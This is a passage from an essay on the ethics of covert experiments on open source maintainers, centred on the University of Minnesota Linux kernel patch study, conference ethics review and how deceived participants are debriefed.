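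How often reviewers miss a flaw also depends heavily on the flaw. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 developers reviewed code with one of two errors in handling users' input. Of the 80 who received a textbook flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, 52 found it. Only 14 of the other 66 noticed that the code accepted negative numbers where it should not have. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 found the database flaw and seven found the other, but 60 never found theirs. Even a realistic covert study could not produce a general detection rate if it used only one kind of flaw.

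Researchers can test how reviewers respond to a contributor's identity without using false names in real projects, by running experiments with people who have consented. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code under invented profiles that randomly presented the author as a junior or a principal engineer. Reviewers rated the supposed junior authors as less competent and their code as worse, although the code was the same. A similar experiment could compare a stranger with a trusted contributor. It would still involve some deception, as the Microsoft study did. The consent form there described the code as "from 4 different engineers", who did not exist, but the participants had agreed to be in a study and could stop at any time.

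The main weakness of these experiments is that a reviewer who misses a flaw in invented code endangers nobody, and so may not try very hard. Some of the Microsoft engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study Butler and colleagues began to require at least one. Other participants may try harder than usual because someone is watching. Those who take part are also unusual, since 357 of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment did not finish it. The detection rate in a busy project could therefore be higher or lower than in the experiments.

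Students' consent can also be less free than it looks. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) recruited 111 master's students from courses at three universities and offered bonus points for taking part. Students could do the exercise and receive the points without letting the researchers use their answers. Maintainers might need a similar option if their employer or project leader had encouraged them to join.

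### Private copies, old bugs and agreeing to later deception

Shen and Sood may be right that asking for consent would have spoiled their experiments, since anyone who looked at a package might have reacted to its popularity. Researchers testing code review have more alternatives, which differ in what they can measure.

| Design | What it can measure | What it misses | Who is deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
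| Recruited developers review planted flaws | How often people miss particular flaws, and what helps them | The habits and workload of a real project | Volunteers, usually about the study's aim |
| Maintainers review patches in a private copy of their project | Whether people and tools catch flaws in familiar code | Everyday inattention | Volunteers, usually about the study's aim |
| Past accidental bugs | Which known flaws got through, and how long they lasted | Undiscovered flaws and deliberate concealment | Nobody |
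| Maintainers agree now to unspecified deception later | Review during ordinary work | People who would not sign up | Volunteers who have agreed to it |
| Leaders agree and reviewers are not told | Unwarned review by a whole team | Projects whose leaders refuse | Reviewers who have not agreed |

A consented experiment would be more realistic if maintainers reviewed patches to a private copy of their own project. Braz and colleagues used code from no existing project so that nobody would have an advantage from knowing it, but real maintainers do have that advantage. Researchers could pay several of a project's maintainers to review a batch of patches, some flawed and most sound, with the usual automated tests running. Nobody would release the copy, so no flaw could reach users. The patches would have to be new, because maintainers remember old ones, as the kernel reviewers did with the console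 patch. The reviewers would still know that they were not working through their normal queue.

Researchers can also study past bugs without running an experiment of their own. They can treat a project's history as a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than the researcher decide how much review each change gets, and compare how many flaws got through. But changes also differ in other ways. Risky changes may attract more reviewers, which would make careful review look ineffective. The evidence so far is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,000 open source projects, which concluded that code review reduces security bugs. They also cite research on Chromium, the open source basis of Google's Chrome browser, which contradicted earlier findings that more reviews and reviewers improve security.

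In records of more than two million code reviews at Google, senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of meeting heavy resistance than junior ones. The records alone can't show whether senior engineers write better code or reviewers go easier on them. Butler and colleagues compared the records with their own consented experiment, in which the code was identical, and estimate very roughly that bias could explain a third of the gap.

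Studying old bugs can still hurt people, because a quoted line of code is easy to trace to the person who wrote it. Vidoni and Díaz Ferreyra call such people "indirect participants", and worry that a project's reputation for security flaws could harm contributors who had nothing to do with the flaws. Reporting results for groups of projects reduces this risk, but makes the work harder for others to check.

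Researchers can come closest to an unannounced test by asking maintainers to consent in advance to unspecified deception. Maintainers would be told the risks and agree that, within stated limits, they might receive a few flawed patches under false names during the next year. They could withdraw at any time, and the researchers would explain everything afterwards. Maintainers would probably be more alert in the first weeks, so researchers could wait before sending any flawed patches. They could also send none to some participants, to see whether the expectation alone changed how those participants reviewed.

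Advance consent to deception works best where a few people review everything and all of them have joined the study. On a public mailing list like the kernel's, people who never signed up would read the fake patches and might answer them, so the study would deceive bystanders as well as volunteers. Participants might also start to suspect honest newcomers of being researchers. Someone inside the project would still have to watch for accepted patches, because a maintainer's consent doesn't cover the people who run the software.

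## Who reviews such studies, and where does review fail?

Wu and Lu could have chosen one of these gentler designs, but nobody outside their team had to approve the one they used. They did not consult an ethics board before sending the patches. The reviewers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, who liked the paper, were therefore probably the first outsiders who could have objected.

### Four favorable reviews

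IEEE S&P took submissions four times a year, and the deadline for the fall round was September 3, 2020, less than two weeks after the last test patch. Four reviewers read the paper. Two recommended accepting it and two were weakly in favor. Those ratings put it in the top 5% of submissions, according to a statement that the program committee (the researchers who choose the conference's papers) published on May 6, 2021. The reviewers noted that the basic threat was already known, but they valued the explanation of why such an attack might be easier than people expected.

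One committee member briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern in a review, but nobody followed up on it. Because of the pandemic and the multiple deadlines, the committee did not meet in person to go through every paper. At its online meeting, it skipped this one because all four reviewers wanted to accept it, and so missed a discussion in which someone might have noticed the problem. Workload may also have contributed. Oprea and Holz (2021), in *Program Chairs’ Welcome*, reported that the committee's 127 members reviewed an average of 22 papers each that year, from 952 submissions.

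After one of the authors announced the paper on Twitter, outsiders objected. Linderud, Torres-Arias and two co-signers wrote an open letter asking the chairs to reconsider the acceptance at once. They were worried about the missing IRB approval and about trust between academics and open source developers, which other researchers depend on. They had spoken to members of the kernel's core team, who seemed unaware of the study and found its effects hard to assess. They also warned that automated tools, which copy changes from the main kernel into other releases, could copy a bad patch without its later fix.

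The letter's signers wrongly claimed that the experiment had introduced exploitable code. They had no good way to check, because nothing in the kernel's public history marked which patches belonged to the study.

The chairs, Oprea and Holz, discussed the concerns with the reviewers, partly on a Zoom call, and then sent the authors to their IRB. An IRB can say whether a study is research on human subjects, but it has no special knowledge of how patches spread between kernel releases or whether developers will go on trusting academics. The Minnesota board replied that the study was not human research, and the chairs and reviewers kept the paper on that basis, although the ruling did not address the letter's other complaints.

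### What the committee conceded and promised

After the kernel developers' ban in April 2021, the full program committee took part in reviewing the paper again. Members discussed the deception, the lack of debriefing, and the risk of accidentally putting bugs into critical software. They judged the study against *The Menlo Report*, which they considered the standard for computing research at a US university, and concluded that it fell short on consent and on balancing risks against benefits. They thought a controlled experiment on a simulated open source project would have been at least as valuable scientifically, with much less potential for harm. A simulated project can't reproduce everyday inattention, but it would probably have been at least as valuable as a live test with only three patches.

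The inquiry committee also found the paper's description of the patches ambiguous and in places misleading, and no longer thought the experiments convincingly supported the main claims. The original reviewers had missed this. The committee pointed out that peer reviewers don't have to analyze source code, so they had largely relied on the authors' description of what the patches did.

Wu and Lu withdrew the paper while the chairs were planning a vote on whether to retract it. The conference therefore never decided whether to publish a study that its own committee considered unethical.

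In the statement, the committee admitted that it had missed the reviewer's comment and, by not discussing the paper, had lost a chance to catch the problem. It added that an IRB's decision is not always enough to show that a study is ethical, since such boards may be completely unfamiliar with many issues in security research, such as how to disclose a vulnerability. Weikeng Chen, a graduate student who knew one of the authors, had gone further in an April 21 email to kernel developers, arguing that the Minnesota IRB had misled both the reviewers and the researchers. That may be fair for the reviewers, but the researchers had finished their experiment months before the board saw it.

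The committee promised a standing ethics review committee for 2022, whose members would have backgrounds in human-subjects research and related fields. It would examine every paper that authors or reviewers thought raised significant ethical concerns, even if an IRB had approved the study, and could reject a paper whatever its technical merit. The submission form would have a box for authors to declare human-subjects research, and the review form would have one for reviewers to flag an ethical concern. The reviewers' box addresses the failure in 2020, when a concern was raised in the text of one review but went no further. The authors' box would probably have made no difference, since Wu and Lu did not think they were studying people.

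The committee the conference set up was weaker than the one it had promised. In the 2022 call for papers, IEEE S&P's *43rd IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*, the organizers wrote that a research ethics committee would check papers reviewers had flagged and might suggest rejection to the chairs. Its members would come from the program committee, and the organizers did not mention any background in human-subjects research. In the 2023 call, IEEE S&P's *44th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*, they again announced the committee as new, which may be why some accounts date it to that year.

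### What authors write about ethics

By 2024, two other leading conferences, the USENIX Security Symposium and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), also described ethics committees in their calls for papers. The fourth, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), gave authors much less guidance. None of the four required authors to discuss ethics.

For their 2025 study, Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers that these conferences published in 2024 and recorded what the authors wrote about ethics. Three researchers developed the categories together using the first 30 papers. After 460 papers, each coder worked alone, and the lead author checked a random tenth of the total.

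| Conference | Papers | Discussed ethics | Involved human subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 416 | 143 (34%) | 68 |
| IEEE S&P | 269 | 75 (28%) | 27 |
| NDSS | 140 | 29 (21%) | 6 |
| CCS | 329 | 68 (21%) | 15 |
| All four | 1,154 | 315 (27%) | 116 |

The other 839 papers did not discuss ethics at all. Most of them concerned theory, proofs, better system designs or methods for finding vulnerabilities, so their authors may have had little to discuss. Of the 116 papers on human subjects, 102 discussed ethics and 64 mentioned informed consent. The most common ethical theme across all the papers was weighing harms against benefits, but only 159 papers (14%) did so.

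These figures can't show how many studies resembled the kernel experiment. Researchers who believe they are testing a process may write nothing about the people involved, and papers that conferences reject on ethical grounds don't appear in the published record.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security researchers, some of whom had served as reviewers, ethics committee members or program chairs. The team recruited them through its professional network, and all had agreed to talk about ethics, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most researchers. Even so, they often relied on instinct and experience, and the team found no standard they all followed.

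One interviewee said that a reviewer can't determine whether research was done ethically, only whether the authors "address the ethics issues in their write-up". In the kernel case, Wu and Lu addressed these issues by acknowledging the burden on maintainers and describing a safeguard, but a reviewer could not have known from the paper that they had not followed the safeguard. Another interviewee had seen authors tell an IRB as little as possible to get an easy approval. The program committee found that the Minnesota board had received too little detail, but did not accuse Wu and Lu of withholding anything on purpose.

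Authors and reviewers also lack an up-to-date standard, since the US Department of Homeland Security has archived *The Menlo Report*. Its principles are still sound and conferences still recommend it, but only 36 of the 1,154 papers mentioned it by name. Some researchers also find it too general to help with hard cases. Sri Ramulu and colleagues recommend that the field expand on it because it offers little practical guidance for new situations.

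### Ethics committees and compulsory sections

In a second study, *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues analyzed 99 calls for papers from the same four conferences, some from as early as 1998, along with 12 messages from program chairs and 37 review forms. Between April 2025 and January 2026 they interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers. They also searched the conferences' papers from 2000 to 2024 for phrases such as "ethical considerations". These phrases were largely absent until the late 2000s, but appeared in 22.3% of papers in 2024. That is slightly below Sri Ramulu and colleagues' 27%, perhaps because a search for set phrases misses some discussions that a reader would notice.

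This trend began before the kernel study. USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in its call for papers in 2013, NDSS in 2015, and the other two in 2017. But none of the four mentioned *The Menlo Report* until 2022, ten years after its publication. The first ethics committees also date from 2022. Nine of the 20 interviewees brought up the kernel paper when explaining why conferences had become stricter. One senior researcher thought it had only been "a catalyst", and gave more weight to growing ethical sensitivity across society. Growth also made informal methods harder to keep up. Program committees were once small enough to discuss every paper in one room, but submissions have more than doubled since 2020.

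Hantke and colleagues describe how an ethics committee usually works. A reviewer flags a paper, and one or two committee members read it and ask the authors questions through the submission system. The committee then makes a recommendation, and the program chairs decide. CCS has no central committee and leaves the task to the chairs who handle each subject area.

This process depends on the first reviewer noticing a problem. Some interviewees worried that reviewers who concentrate on technical matters would miss ethical ones, and one suggested that the committee also check a random sample of unflagged papers.

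Compulsory ethics sections put the responsibility on authors. One interviewee explained that this is needed because the papers with the worst ethical problems are often those whose authors don't realize that ethics applies to them. USENIX required an ethics section in every submission to its 2025 conference, which many authors did not expect. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. For 2026, USENIX asked authors to attest that they had read the ethics guidelines, believed their research was ethical, and had included an ethics appendix. The chairs could reject a paper without review if its ethics statements were missing or inadequate.

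More than half of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their work. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security in 2025 than for any other conference. But a program chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mostly because of the automatic rejections. Two junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior researcher compared the rule to complicated password requirements, which lead people to reuse their passwords.

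USENIX has since made the ethics appendix optional, though "strongly encouraged", in its *USENIX Security '27 Preliminary Call for Papers*. Reviewers still have to evaluate the ethics of every submission, and the conference can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. The organizers expect most papers to need only limited analysis and want to save serious effort for new or substantial risks. Hantke and colleagues had recommended a compulsory section with clearly defined exceptions.

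A compulsory ethics section probably would not have stopped the kernel paper, which already discussed ethics. More pointed questions might have helped. According to Hantke and colleagues, the questions in the 2026 USENIX guidelines cover who the stakeholders are, how the research affects them, what the researchers did to reduce harm, and why they decided to go ahead. Wu and Lu would have struggled to answer the first without listing the maintainers, but they would have been answering it in September, after the maintainers had reviewed the patches.

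### What a late review can still do

A conference's main power is to refuse publication. Researchers need papers at leading conferences for their careers, so the prospect of rejection may discourage them from running unethical studies. A former program chair told Hantke and colleagues that people inclined to act unethically would have no incentive to change if conferences never rejected anyone for it. This deterrent was missing in 2020, when a covert test of maintainers could receive two "accept" scores.

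Rejection is less effective if another conference accepts the paper. One of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees had seen this happen among the four leading venues. Two others thought publication in a minor venue would have little impact and do little for an author's career. Hantke and colleagues add that if a study goes unpublished, other researchers may run a similar experiment and do more harm. Some of Sri Ramulu and colleagues' interviewees would publish certain flawed studies if the results were useful or if others could learn from the mistakes. Others would reject any paper with serious ethical problems to avoid setting a precedent.

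Conferences have occasionally compromised by publishing a paper with a note about its ethics. One example is *Encore*, a 2015 paper on measuring web censorship that raised concerns about risks to users in countries with repressive governments. In his April 2021 email, Chen mentioned another, an NDSS paper about a browser bug. Readers learn from the note that the committee had doubts, and the committee can use it to explain how it reached its decision. But the authors still get their publication, and many people read papers as preprints, where the note may not appear. A note on the kernel paper would have warned other researchers but would not have helped the maintainers.

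A late review can sometimes limit ongoing harm. When the complaints reached the conference in late 2020, the maintainers still did not know which patches had been part of a test. The chairs asked only for an IRB ruling, but they could also have made publication conditional on telling the maintainers. The kernel developers would then have known months before Pakki's patches arrived, and might have been less suspicious of him.

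A conference could not have given the maintainers a choice about taking part, because the experiment was over before the paper was submitted. An interviewee in Sri Ramulu and colleagues' study called the field's reliance on judging research after it is done "pretty fundamentally broken".

### Who falls outside these checks

A conference can review only the work that people submit to it. Institutional review boards (IRBs) cover only research at institutions that have one, and they review only work they consider human research. Many people who could test maintainers are subject to neither kind of review.

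Some university researchers have no ethics board to consult. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Ethics in Security Research* (2022), surveyed 248 security researchers, about 92% of them in China. Only 16.1% said their institution had an IRB or similar body for any subject, and only 6.0% said it could guide security research. More than half relied on their own judgment to spot ethical problems in their projects. The survey is a few years old and is weak evidence about other countries, but researchers elsewhere report similar problems. In nine of the 2024 papers that Sri Ramulu and colleagues read, the authors wrote that they had wanted a board's approval but had no board to ask.

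Companies can usually do such work without outside review. In the United States, IRB approval is required for government-funded research on human subjects, and universities generally extend the requirement to the rest of their research, but a company spending its own money may not need it. One of Sri Ramulu and colleagues' interviewees said that firms don't usually have an ethics department to consult, and had obtained IRB review for one project only because university researchers were also working on it. Another, who had experience of both settings, thought academics were too cautious and industry was "dramatically under-cautious". Companies' lawyers and concern for reputation provide some safeguards, but mainly for the company itself.

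Independent researchers may have no employer or review board to answer to. Birsan's dependency-confusion experiment stayed within limits because he had permission from the companies he targeted, and bug bounty rules partly served as an ethics review. Someone who tests how volunteers review code and publishes the results on a blog would face no comparable check.

A government test of whether one system is secure, or of what one AI model can do, may not count as research under the Common Rule, and the testers may never submit a paper. Any ethics review then depends on the agency's own procedures, including at agencies that test AI agents.

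A project's own rules cover more people. The kernel's guidelines apply to anyone who does research on its developers, whether at a university, a company or a government agency. These rules are harder to enforce, because the developers would first have to discover the deception, and someone they banned could return under another name.

### Would earlier review slow useful work?

Hantke and colleagues asked their interviewees to rate seven possible reforms from 1 to 5.

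| Proposal | Average rating | A doubt that interviewees raised |
|---|---|---|
| Outside ethics experts on ethics committees | 4.60 | They may not know the technical field |
| Teaching material for particular research methods | 4.60 | Authors may only skim it |
| Mentoring for new committee members | 4.25 | Good mentoring takes time |
| Ethics training for reviewers | 4.10 | Reviewers are already overstretched |
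| One ethics committee for all four conferences | 4.00 | The conferences have different managements and tight schedules |
| Published summaries of ethics discussions | 3.90 | They mean more work, and may reveal sensitive details |
| A badge for exemplary ethical reflection | 2.45 | Ethics is too subjective to grade |

The ratings are probably too high, because the researchers told interviewees to ignore feasibility. More importantly, none of these proposals would require anyone to examine a study before it starts. Better teaching might have made Wu and Lu reconsider in the summer of 2020, but the other reforms would mostly have improved the review they got that autumn.

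Other proposals do address timing. Researchers could register a study's design before running it, as they often do in medicine, and an ethics committee could comment then. Hantke and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Dirksen and others that proposes federated review boards for early review. Many of the people Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed wanted a field-wide ethics body to advise on study designs, though they did not know who would staff or pay for it. Hantke and colleagues favor a steering body that would also coordinate the conferences' policies, and have started a public wiki to collect those policies and discuss new ones.

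Two senior researchers told Hantke and colleagues about a voluntary service that answered authors' questions about ethics and closed because few people used it. One explanation was that the authors who most need advice often haven't thought about ethics beforehand. Wu and Lu probably wouldn't have used such a service, since they didn't think their study needed IRB review.

Making early review compulsory would solve that problem, but it would slow research down and require more reviewers. One of Sri Ramulu and colleagues' interviewees described waiting about three months for an IRB. Such a delay could matter when researchers have found a flaw that criminals might already be using. Program chairs already have trouble finding enough reviewers. Two of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that few submissions have raised serious ethical concerns, and did not want to punish everyone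 for the misconduct of a few. The backlash against compulsory ethics sections, which take far less effort than a full review, suggests that many researchers would resent compulsory review.

These are good reasons not to review every security study in advance, but they hardly apply to covert tests of maintainers, which are rare and seldom urgent. The weakness that Wu and Lu investigated had been known for years, and they sent their patches nine months before the conference where they planned to present the work. A three-month wait might have made them miss one submission deadline. But the delay would have been worthwhile only if the reviewers understood software development. The Minnesota board, working from a description with little detail, might have cleared the study just as readily in July.

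Early review could therefore be limited to studies that deceive people or interfere with systems in use. Researchers would still have to recognize that their own study qualified, and Wu and Lu did not recognize that their study involved human subjects. But whether people count as human subjects is a legal question, and an entire program committee could not agree on it. Researchers could much more easily answer whether their study will send anyone a false statement without telling them that it is research, and Wu and Lu would have had to answer yes.

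## What are deceived maintainers owed afterwards?

If a review board lets researchers deceive maintainers, the researchers still have to tell the maintainers the truth at some point. Psychologists call this debriefing, which means explaining what the study did, why it misled people and what those people can now ask for. The kernel reviewers got most of this information months late, and only after other developers had exposed the study.

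### What debriefing is for

A maintainer who has reviewed a planted patch believes that a stranger made an honest mistake. Debriefing corrects that belief, which matters most if the maintainer might still act on it by applying the patch or coaching its supposed author. Debriefing should also deal with distress. Athabasca University's *Principle H* quotes a definition by McBurney (1998) that includes removing possible harmful effects of the deception as one aim. A reviewer who feels foolish may feel better on hearing that most others missed the same flaw. Debriefing also gives people in a covert study, who never had a chance to refuse, a late choice about whether the researchers may keep their data.

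The best-known standards come from the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2002). Standard 8.07 lets psychologists deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible, and never about research they expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception to participants "as early as is feasible, preferably at the conclusion of their participation" (quoted in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong), and no later than the end of data collection. They must also let participants withdraw their data. Standard 8.08, reproduced in Texas State University's *Research Ethics*, requires psychologists to offer participants prompt information about the study's nature, results and conclusions, correct any misconceptions they know of, and take reasonable steps to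 limit any harm they discover.

The code binds psychologists, not computer scientists, but universities borrow from it. Radford University (2024) applies the same rules on timing and withdrawal to researchers in general. Brandeis University's *Deception in Research* generally bars researchers from deceiving people who would not have agreed to take part had they known everything. Researchers can only guess beforehand whether someone would have agreed, and debriefing lets them check.

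The timing rule presumably allows a delay because a participant who learns the truth early may warn the others. On a public mailing list, one reply exposing the deception would be enough to end a study. But the rule doesn't limit how long data collection can last. In a year-long study, researchers could wait twelve months to tell the first reviewer and still comply, so long studies also need a deadline for telling each person.

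Computer scientists do not consistently debrief the people they deceive. Xiao and colleagues describe a 2022 study that, much like the Princeton–Radboud project, sent organizations requests for personal data under aliases. The researchers later told the organizations the study's purpose and findings. In a 2011 study, by contrast, 102 fake accounts connected with more than 8,000 real Facebook users who did not know the accounts were fake. Xiao and colleagues write that people in such studies should ideally learn the truth after each interaction or when the study ends.

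### What the kernel reviewers learned, and from whom

Wu and Lu never sent the correct patches that their safeguard called for. Even if they had, the main deception would have continued, because the patches would have come from the same invented contributor. The maintainer would have seen a conscientious stranger correcting a mistake.

The researchers had finished collecting data by September 3, 2020, when papers for that round of the conference were due. Under the psychologists' rule, they should have told the reviewers by then. Instead, they apologized to "the maintainers involved" in an FAQ published on December 15, after the argument on Twitter, and did not name the patches. A reviewer could have read the whole FAQ without realizing it was about them. Wu and Lu wrote that they had used a random email account so that nobody could trace the maintainers through the researchers' own emails,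 but this also made it harder for the maintainers to recognize themselves.

The reviewers most likely learned the truth from other kernel developers, who found the email threads on April 21, 2021. Four days later, nearly eight months after the conference deadline, the researchers asked to publish those threads.

The developers who answered Wu's general question in August 2020 also deserved an explanation. The University of Minnesota researchers said in their open letter that they had included the community's feedback in the paper, but the developers had given their opinions without knowing the one fact most likely to change their minds.

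### What the open letter did and did not supply

The April 24, 2021, letter was a much better apology than the FAQ, but it left out most of what a reviewer would need.

| What a reviewer needs to know | FAQ, December 2020 | Open letter, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a live test? | Yes | Yes |
| Was I in it? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Which patches were bad? | Not stated | Withheld until reviewers consented |
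| Did any bad code get in? | No | No |
| Why did nobody ask me? | The authors did not think it was human research | Maintainers would have looked out for the patches |
| What are the authors sorry for? | Wasted time, a misleading abstract and the late ethics review | The method, the secrecy and the wasted effort |
| Can I withdraw my data? | Not offered | Not offered |

Das (2021), in *The Linux Kernel Team May Not Be Entirely Happy*, complained that the letter read more like an explanation than an apology. This is a little unfair, because the researchers opened by apologizing, called the method inappropriate, and ended by apologizing "unconditionally" for a breach of trust. Explanation is also part of debriefing. The letter was weak because it hardly explained the patches, though it explained the researchers' intentions at length.

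The researchers had a reasonable motive for withholding the patches, since anyone who saw them could find out which reviewers had answered. But in September they could have debriefed each of the handful of reviewers by private email without exposing anyone. By late April they had to debrief the reviewers and satisfy the whole kernel community at the same time, and each task made the other harder.

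The community needed to know exactly which submissions were part of the experiments. *Linux Foundation's Demands to University for Bad Patches* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2021) quotes the foundation's demand for everything needed to identify "all proposals of known-vulnerable code" from any experiment at the university. A reader commenting on LWN's *A statement on the UMN mess* (2021) asked for each test email's message ID, a unique label that lets anyone look up the email's time and contents in the archive. The researchers supplied the threads on April 27, when people who had followed the story since November had waited five months. One LWN reader who had come to the story late was glad not to have spent months wondering what had happened (mpg, 2021, in *"Full disclosure" from the University of Minnesota*).

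A debriefing also has to be accurate. The researchers wrote in the open letter that the three incorrect patches were "never committed to the code". Three days later, they disclosed that the cryptography patch had entered the kernel. A maintainer who relied on the letter would have had no reason to look for that patch.

Reactions to the apology differed. In the mailing-list thread under the University of Minnesota letter, Giacomo Tesio thanked the researchers for work he called "noble and brave" and hoped for more secret tests. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, asked whether Tesio had any consideration for people who review patches in the evening in their spare time. Tarreau wrote that everyone already knew the kernel needed more reviewers and that pointing this out was easier than helping, and he suggested that Tesio might like to review some patches.

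### What a permanent public archive changes

Leaving kernel maintainers' names out of a paper protects them only weakly. In a laboratory, the researcher usually holds the only record of what a participant did, but an exchange with a kernel maintainer goes immediately into a public archive, and the archive's operators explain how to copy all of it. A reader who has a quoted phrase, a few lines of code or an approximate date can search for the original email and find the reviewer's name. Wu and Lu disguised their code examples, which protected the reviewers for about five months. Researchers should tell reviewers plainly that they may be identifiable, and should not promise them anonymity.

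Maintainers also can't withdraw their data as fully as participants in a laboratory study can. Researchers can delete a reviewer's entry from their own files, leave it out of their results and not quote it, but they can't recall the email thread from everyone who has a copy. If they persuaded an archive's operators to remove the thread, the project would lose part of its record of why it rejected a change.

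Withdrawals can distort the results too, since people who missed a flaw have more reason to withdraw than people who caught it. Suppose 60 people each review one planted flaw and 30 miss it, a rate of 50%. If six of those 30 withdraw, the rate falls to 24 out of 54, or 44%. The problem is manageable if the researchers report how many people withdrew, because readers can then work out that the original rate was between 40% and 50%. But in a study with only three patches, one withdrawal could remove a third of the evidence.

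Explaining the deception does not remove a flaw that has entered a repository, and developers may already have copied it into older releases, company versions or other projects. The researchers therefore also have to find every copy, tell whoever maintains it, and supply a tested fix. They should do this before anything else, because users are at risk until it is done.

Even a rejected patch needs attention because it remains in the archive, where someone with the same minor bug may find and reuse it. Bad patches do get resubmitted, and the study's own console patch was a near-copy of an earlier one. Researchers can't edit an old email, but they can reply in the same thread to warn that the patch contains a deliberate flaw. Anyone who later finds the patch will probably find the warning too.

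Maintainers may also doubt a debriefing, because an attacker they had caught could claim to be a researcher too. Someone on the kernel mailing list asked Wu and Lu for proof that they had only been testing the review process for their University of Minnesota paper. The writer asked whether they had told trusted people in advance, left a statement with a notary, or published a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a document. Researchers can publish a hash of their plan before a study without revealing the plan, then release the plan afterwards so that anyone can check that the two match. A match proves that the plan existed before the study, but not that the researchers would have followed it.

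### The Indiana University phishing experiment

The best evidence on how people react to a debriefing comes from a phishing experiment on university students. In *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) describe testing, in April 2005, whether students at Indiana University were more likely to give away their passwords if the request seemed to come from a friend. The researchers identified friendships from public social network pages and chose targets aged 18 to 24. They sent each target an email with a forged sender and a link to a site that asked for a university password but was clearly not the university's. They checked each password against the university's login system without storing it.

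Of 487 students who got a message in a friend's name, 349 (72%) entered a valid password. In a control group, 15 of 94 (16%) did so after getting a message from an invented person with a university address. The study's 1,731 participants were 921 people who received phishing messages and 810 whose addresses the researchers had used as false senders.

The full ethics board approved the phishing study's use of deception and waived consent, because warning people would have spoiled the result. Afterwards the researchers emailed participants to explain their part in the experiment and directed them to a blog where they could comment anonymously.

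The campus support center received 30 complaints, equal to 1.7% of the participants. Seven people (0.4%) asked the researchers to exclude them, and the researchers did. Within three days the blog had 440 posts, most of them supportive, but the critics were furious. Some called the study unethical, illegal or useless, and wanted the researchers fired, prosecuted or expelled. Many believed the researchers had broken into their email accounts, because they did not know how easy it is to forge a sender's address. Others objected to the researchers' use of information that they themselves had posted publicly.

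Nobody who posted on the blog admitted being fooled. Many wrote that they would never fall for such a trick and were posting on behalf of friends who had. The people who felt most embarrassed probably said nothing, so the 30 complaints are a poor measure of how many people were upset.

### When telling people does harm

Much of this anger came after the debriefing, and some students would never have known about the experiment without it, so in that sense the debriefing did cause distress. Every participant was supposed to be debriefed, so there was no comparison group to show how much distress it added. It also addressed worries that some students already had. Some whose names the researchers had used heard from puzzled friends and thought they had a computer virus, and some may have changed their passwords and installed antivirus software for nothing. These students would have been better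 off with an earlier explanation than with none.

The way the researchers collected feedback caused separate harm. They wanted people to be able to speak anonymously, so they used a blog where anyone could post without giving a name. After a popular technology site linked to it, outsiders posted abuse aimed at students who had complained. The researchers spent considerable effort removing offensive messages and shut the blog down after three days.

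A later Indiana experiment left debriefing out. *More Internet users may be taking phishing bait than thought* (2006) reported that Markus Jakobsson and Jacob Ratkiewicz sent eBay users messages that looked like questions from other users. Each message linked to the real eBay site, and the researchers learned that somebody had logged in but not the password. They estimated that a single attack might catch as many as 14% of its targets. The university's ethics board agreed to omit debriefing because it judged that debriefing was the only step that could hurt anyone. People might feel embarrassed, or wrongly conclude that the researchers had taken their passwords.

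Peter Finn and Jakobsson defended this approach in a 2007 paper. They argued that nobody has an absolute right to know the truth, and pointed out that US rules require researchers to inform participants afterwards only when appropriate. They reasoned that silence may be kinder if a study leaves people no worse off and the explanation would upset them. The American Psychological Association's 1982 principles, which Athabasca University quotes, also allowed researchers to delay or withhold an explanation for scientific or humane reasons, but gave them a special responsibility to monitor the research and make sure participants came to no harm.

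*Ethical phishing experiments have to lie?* (2009), a sharp reply published by the internet research group CAIDA, objects that on this reasoning, researchers must deceive people completely because people would be upset to learn that they had been deceived. It also questions whether researchers must choose between full consent and none. People who know they will be observed for the next hour will probably change their behavior, but they may not keep it up for a year. And if phishing is such a serious problem, even a cautious estimate from people who had consented might be enough to persuade policymakers.

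The objection about complete deception is a good one, because researchers who benefit from staying silent are badly placed to judge whether silence is kind to the people they deceived. The eBay case for omitting a debriefing still has some merit, since the researchers held no passwords, the targets had nothing to repair, and most would never have learned of the deception without a debriefing.

None of this carries over well to code review. The exchange with the reviewer is public, the researchers intend to publish a paper about it, and other developers may work out the connection, as they did in 2021. A maintainer who learns the truth that way is embarrassed anyway and has nobody to ask. There may also be code to remove. The better lesson from Indiana is to tell people privately first, explain how the deception worked, and keep outsiders out of the place where they respond. A public notice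 should be enough for people who only saw a fake patch on the mailing list.

### A model notice for a code-review study

Suppose a university team sends 12 flawed patches to an open source project over four weeks. The project's release coordinator has agreed to the study and holds a list of the patches, and an ethics board has waived the requirement for reviewers' consent. The professor in charge should send each reviewer a personal notice from a university address on the day data collection ends, and no more than 30 days after that person's review. If flawed code enters any repository, the team should tell the coordinator immediately and the reviewers the same day, even if telling them ends the study. The coordinator should separately confirm to reviewers that the notice is genuine, since an unexpected email about a secret experiment looks a lot like phishing.

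A week later, the team should publicly post the full list of patches. The delay gives reviewers time to prepare, and with the full list, the project doesn't have to search through everything the university has ever sent.

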